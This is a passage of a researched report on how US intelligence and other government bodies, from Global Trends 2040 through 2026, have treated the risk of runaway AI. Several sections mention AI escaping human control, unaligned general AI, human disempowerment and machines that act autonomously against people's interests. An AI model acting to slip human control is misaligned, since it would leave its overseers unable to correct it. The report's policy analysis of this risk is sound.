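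JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, was more dismissive in a January 2017 study for the Defense Department. It reported that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats from AI uninformed at best. The study still mentioned the idea, so it would be wrong to call Global Trends 2040 the first official mention by any part of the US government.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress, issued its final report on 1 March 2021, about five weeks before Global Trends 2040 was released. The report focused mostly on competition with China, but it also recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Matheny also served on the commission, according to *Dr. Jason Matheny*, a biographical page from the Center for a New American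 Security, a think tank.

Global Trends 2040 is the earliest known publication in which a US intelligence body, writing in its own name, lists runaway AI or anything like it as an existential risk. The statement is official in the sense that a government body published it, but the intelligence agencies had not agreed on it.

Even the narrow claim is provisional. A sentence in an edition of Global Trends from before 2012, or in an obscure report from another agency, could overturn it. Secret documents are a bigger gap in the evidence, because the NIC's analysts could have discussed superintelligence in papers for officials after the subject became fashionable in the mid-2010s. Under the executive order on classified information, records generally come up for automatic declassification at the end of the year in which they turn 25, so a secret paper from 2016 could stay secret until the end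 of 2041, or longer if its agency obtains an exemption.

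## How the report was received and what US intelligence has said since

When *Global Trends 2040* came out in April 2021, journalists and foreign-policy writers mostly discussed its forecasts about China, democracy and the aftermath of COVID-19. Its warning about runaway AI seems to have received almost no attention.

### The coverage in April 2021

Bloomberg News' *U.S. Spy Agencies Warn of Threats From Digital Currency to AI* (2021) lists AI among the threats in its headline but does not mention existential risk. It highlights eight trends, two of which involve AI: AI will improve existing weapons, and it will help governments and other groups manipulate populations. Bloomberg also attributed the forecast to "the U.S. intelligence community", although the National Intelligence Council (NIC) had said in the report's foreword that the forecast was not the community's coordinated view.

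CBS News' *World will face "more intense and cascading global challenges"* was more careful and said that the report reflected only the NIC's view. It described AI's benefits for healthcare, transport and education, then warned about constant tracking and synthetic media that could make it hard to know what is real. It did not mention the paragraph on page 65 either.

Stewart Patrick of the Council on Foreign Relations called the report "a harrowing read" in his CFR column, *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* (2021). He thought it was the most explicit edition yet in conceding that the United States would no longer dominate the world. He used the word "runaway" about climate change, not AI. World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community Looks Ahead With Anxiety* opens just as gloomily, with a Leonard Cohen lyric about the future being murder.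 It then turns to the report's five scenarios, none of which includes an AI catastrophe.

Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, focused instead on the hopeful scenario *Renaissance of Democracies*, in which open societies out-innovate closed ones. The scenario assumes that leading scientists from Russia and China will seek asylum in the West, but Aftergood pointed out that US immigration rules made it hard for foreign AI specialists to stay. He thought such mismatches between the scenario and current policy could make the report "useful instead of merely interesting". He also doubted that open societies would always have better technology, since Russia was making progress in military robotics despite its repression. In his post, Aftergood treated AI as something countries compete over and did not discuss whether it could escape control.

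The Upheaval, a newsletter launched the day before Global Trends 2040 came out, complained that the report seemed to be getting little attention. The newsletter's author read the forecast as a warning that identity politics could tear societies apart, and credited the report to the CIA in the headline.

Reporters probably missed the paragraph because the report was 156 pages long and neither the executive summary nor the technology chapter's key takeaways would have led them to it on page 65. Interest in AI was also much lower then, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

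Existential-risk researchers had more reason to notice the paragraph, because a government body had just published a list of dangers very similar to theirs. But there is no known substantial discussion of it by these researchers, either on the forums where they publish much of their work or in later papers. This finding is based on press coverage, government documents and a few later studies, not a complete search of forum archives, so a comment or footnote could have been missed. The paragraph, on page 65, has a reputation as US intelligence's first official mention of catastrophic AI risk, so someone must have read it, but there is no sign that it started a debate.

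### The end of Global Trends

On 20 August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told ODNI staff that she was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote Global Trends. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, the decision was part of a much larger cut. ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees when Gabbard took over in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, and she planned to reduce that to about 1,300. President Trump had discussed closing ODNI. Axios lists only one other unit as cut entirely, the External Research Council, a group of senior advisers set up in late 2024.

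Gabbard also stopped the 2025 edition of Global Trends, which the group had already drafted. In a fact sheet about the cuts, ODNI accused "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" of using the group to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and concluded that it violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards". ODNI added that the draft's political agenda conflicted with "all of the current President's national security priorities".

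The fact sheet does not name a standard that the draft violated or quote from the draft. A forecast can contradict a president's priorities and still meet every analytic standard. The drafters may have engaged in advocacy, but nobody can check this without the text.

Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer who had served on the NIC, rejected ODNI's accusation in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, an article in The National Interest. He called it "nonsensical" to anyone who knew the earlier editions and how the NIC produced them. He argued that hardly any other intelligence product is as detached from current policy debates, because Global Trends looks fifteen to twenty years ahead and identifies problems without proposing solutions. He also credited earlier editions with foreseeing global pandemics and increased migration. Pillar's argument makes the accusation less plausible, but the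 record of earlier editions doesn't prove that the 2025 draft met the same standard.

Former officials gave the New York Times another explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that Global Trends had ever had a political agenda and called Gabbard's attack on the analysts' professionalism "basically offensive and wrong".

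Nothing is publicly known about how the draft treated AI. ODNI's fact sheet does not mention the subject, and the former officials' complaint was about climate change. The 2025 edition would have been the first since ChatGPT made AI a major political issue, so it probably would have covered AI in more depth than its predecessor. But the NIC might have expanded, repeated or dropped the warning about runaway AI. No evidence links the warning to Gabbard's decision.

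Some other changes affected people who might have studied such dangers. Gabbard told IARPA, which Jason Matheny once ran, to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts" that might never be relevant. She also moved the core work of a center for counterproliferation and biosecurity into other parts of ODNI, including the NIC. The NIC survived and helped write the next Annual Threat Assessment, but that report looks mainly at the coming year. Straight Arrow News notes that a future administration would find it hard to revive Global Trends quickly, because each edition takes months of work and normally comes out just after a president takes office.

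### The assessment that Congress ordered

The US government's most thorough look at catastrophic AI risk since 2021 came from outside the intelligence agencies, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The two agencies asked a research center that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security to write the report. The report's findings do not necessarily represent the department's official view.

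Unlike the NIC, Willis and colleagues distinguish existential risks from global catastrophic ones, and they reserve "existential" for human extinction. They cover six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics (including engineered ones), climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Of the four dangers on page 65, they leave out only nanotechnology weapons.

The assessment addresses loss of control of AI as well as misuse. It predicts that AI will do harm partly by making other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. But it also says that AI could result in "human disempowerment", and its chart of risks lists "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing dangers.

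The NIC called all four of its dangers "low-probability". Willis and colleagues give numbers where they can. They put the yearly chance of a volcanic supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2 percent over the 30 years Congress asked about. They report estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80 percent. They give no number for an AI catastrophe, calling its likelihood "deeply uncertain". They say it depends on human decisions and that there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling to go on. This is less reassuring than the NIC's "low-probability" label, since a risk that nobody can estimate may not be low.

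Willis and colleagues also differ from the NIC on the remedy. The NIC recommended resilience, but their table of possible measures marks response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because how a catastrophe would unfold and what it would leave behind are too uncertain. The measures they do list would take effect earlier. Developers could build safer systems or pause until safety protocols are in place, and people could supervise high-risk decisions, monitor systems after release and keep the ability to roll them back. The table lists options, so the fact that a pause appears there does not mean that RAND recommended one.

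Two people connect this work to Global Trends 2040. Willis and colleagues thank Matheny, by then the head of RAND, for advice on managing global risks, and Jeff Alstott for putting them in touch with other scholars. Matheny had reviewed early drafts or outlines of the NIC's report, and Alstott probably had too. But people who care about catastrophic risk are often involved in several projects on it, so this overlap doesn't show that page 65 influenced Congress or RAND.

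### What the agencies jointly said in 2026

The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 has a roughly one-page section on AI, which mostly covers economic and military competition (ODNI, 2026). ODNI calls China the most capable competitor and says Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. It also describes how armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions.

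Two sentences in the section are about control. In one, the agencies call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. In the other, they call for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before certain applications come into wide use. These applications include weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, so the agencies may have been thinking of a drone that picks the wrong target as much as a system that resists being shut down. They do not mention extinction or say what would happen if humans lost control.

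These sentences are milder than the paragraph on page 65, but they have more authority because the agencies issued them jointly. By 2026 the agencies had jointly accepted that keeping control of AI was a national security concern, but not that losing control of it would be an existential catastrophe.

Gabbard went a little further when she presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March, saying that humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She had told the senators at the start that she was conveying the intelligence community's assessment, not her personal opinions. Her wording is closer to "runaway AI" than anything in the assessment's AI section, since it describes machines that act against people's interests on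 their own. She spoke seven months after abolishing the group responsible for page 65. Neither her statement nor the AI section refers to Global Trends 2040, and the concern was common enough by then that the agencies would not have needed to take it from that report.

The journalist Ken Klippenstein drew the opposite lesson from the same assessment. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), he argues that talk of human extinction is hysteria and that the intelligence agencies are more sensible. In his account, they think AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". He quotes the two sentences about control and a third about AI's effect on national security, and says these are all the eighteen agencies have to say about the dangers of AI. He also cites a Department of Homeland Security threat assessment that lists problems such as deepfakes, cybercrime and the spread of chemical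 and biological knowledge, most of them familiar crimes that AI makes easier.

Klippenstein is right that the assessment does not predict extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising. But it does warn that humans must keep control of machines, which is hard to describe as the magnification of an old threat. The assessment also looks only a short way ahead, which limits what can be inferred from its omissions. An analyst who thought AI might escape control in 2035 would have little reason to say so in a report about 2026. Global Trends was the series where such a possibility belonged, and the NIC included it there in 2021. A US intelligence body had therefore once gone further, although this doesn't contradict Klippenstein about the agencies' joint view.

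Klippenstein also relies on RAND's 2024 assessment, which he says treats AI as an "entropy" engine that adds chaos to existing problems. His summary is fair to part of the assessment but leaves out the possibility of human disempowerment.

### Congress and the White House since August 2026

On 31 August 2026, the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies but does not speak for them, released a bipartisan review of how the government had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. Its press release, *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (2026), lists twenty recommendations, including one to address "Black Swan" risks from advances in AI. The NIC's 2012 list of "black swans" did not include AI.

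The committee was mainly worried about what people would do with AI, although the phrase suggests something like page 65. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* found that the AI passages were mostly about terrorism, including the danger that models could help "any rogue actor" carry out more destructive attacks. 凤凰网's *911事件25年后，美国又嗅到了新威胁* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's coverage, adds that the committee thought it very difficult to control such uses completely, even though AI companies try to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. "Control" here means stopping people from misusing a model, which is a different problem from a model slipping out of human control.

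Rivalry with China is the other main theme. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), in its section on new technologies, urges the agencies to adopt advanced AI so that the United States keeps its advantage. It also quotes testimony by Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who compared AI to the "failure of imagination" before the September 11 attacks. He warned that the technology was advancing faster than institutions were adapting, and that private companies held the most important information about it.

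The committee did not connect any of this to the paragraph from 2021. Elsewhere in the review, it recalled the 9/11 Commission's advice that the government should make imagination a routine, even bureaucratic, activity, for example by studying unfamiliar threats and working out what signs to watch for. The Strategic Futures Group, which ODNI had abolished a year earlier, had been one of the places where analysts did a version of this work.

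On 4 October 2026, President Trump chose Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, to lead a new government task force on AI. Trump called it the "Super Intelligence Force" because he wanted to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so the name does not imply concern about systems that surpass humans. The task force's stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests. Other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

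The reported announcement does not mention loss of control and has no known connection to Global Trends 2040. It also gives Clayton the unusual combination of warning the president about dangers from AI, as Director of National Intelligence, and keeping the United States ahead in AI, as head of the task force. If his analysts concluded that the race itself was making a loss of control more likely, their warning would conflict with the task force's goal.
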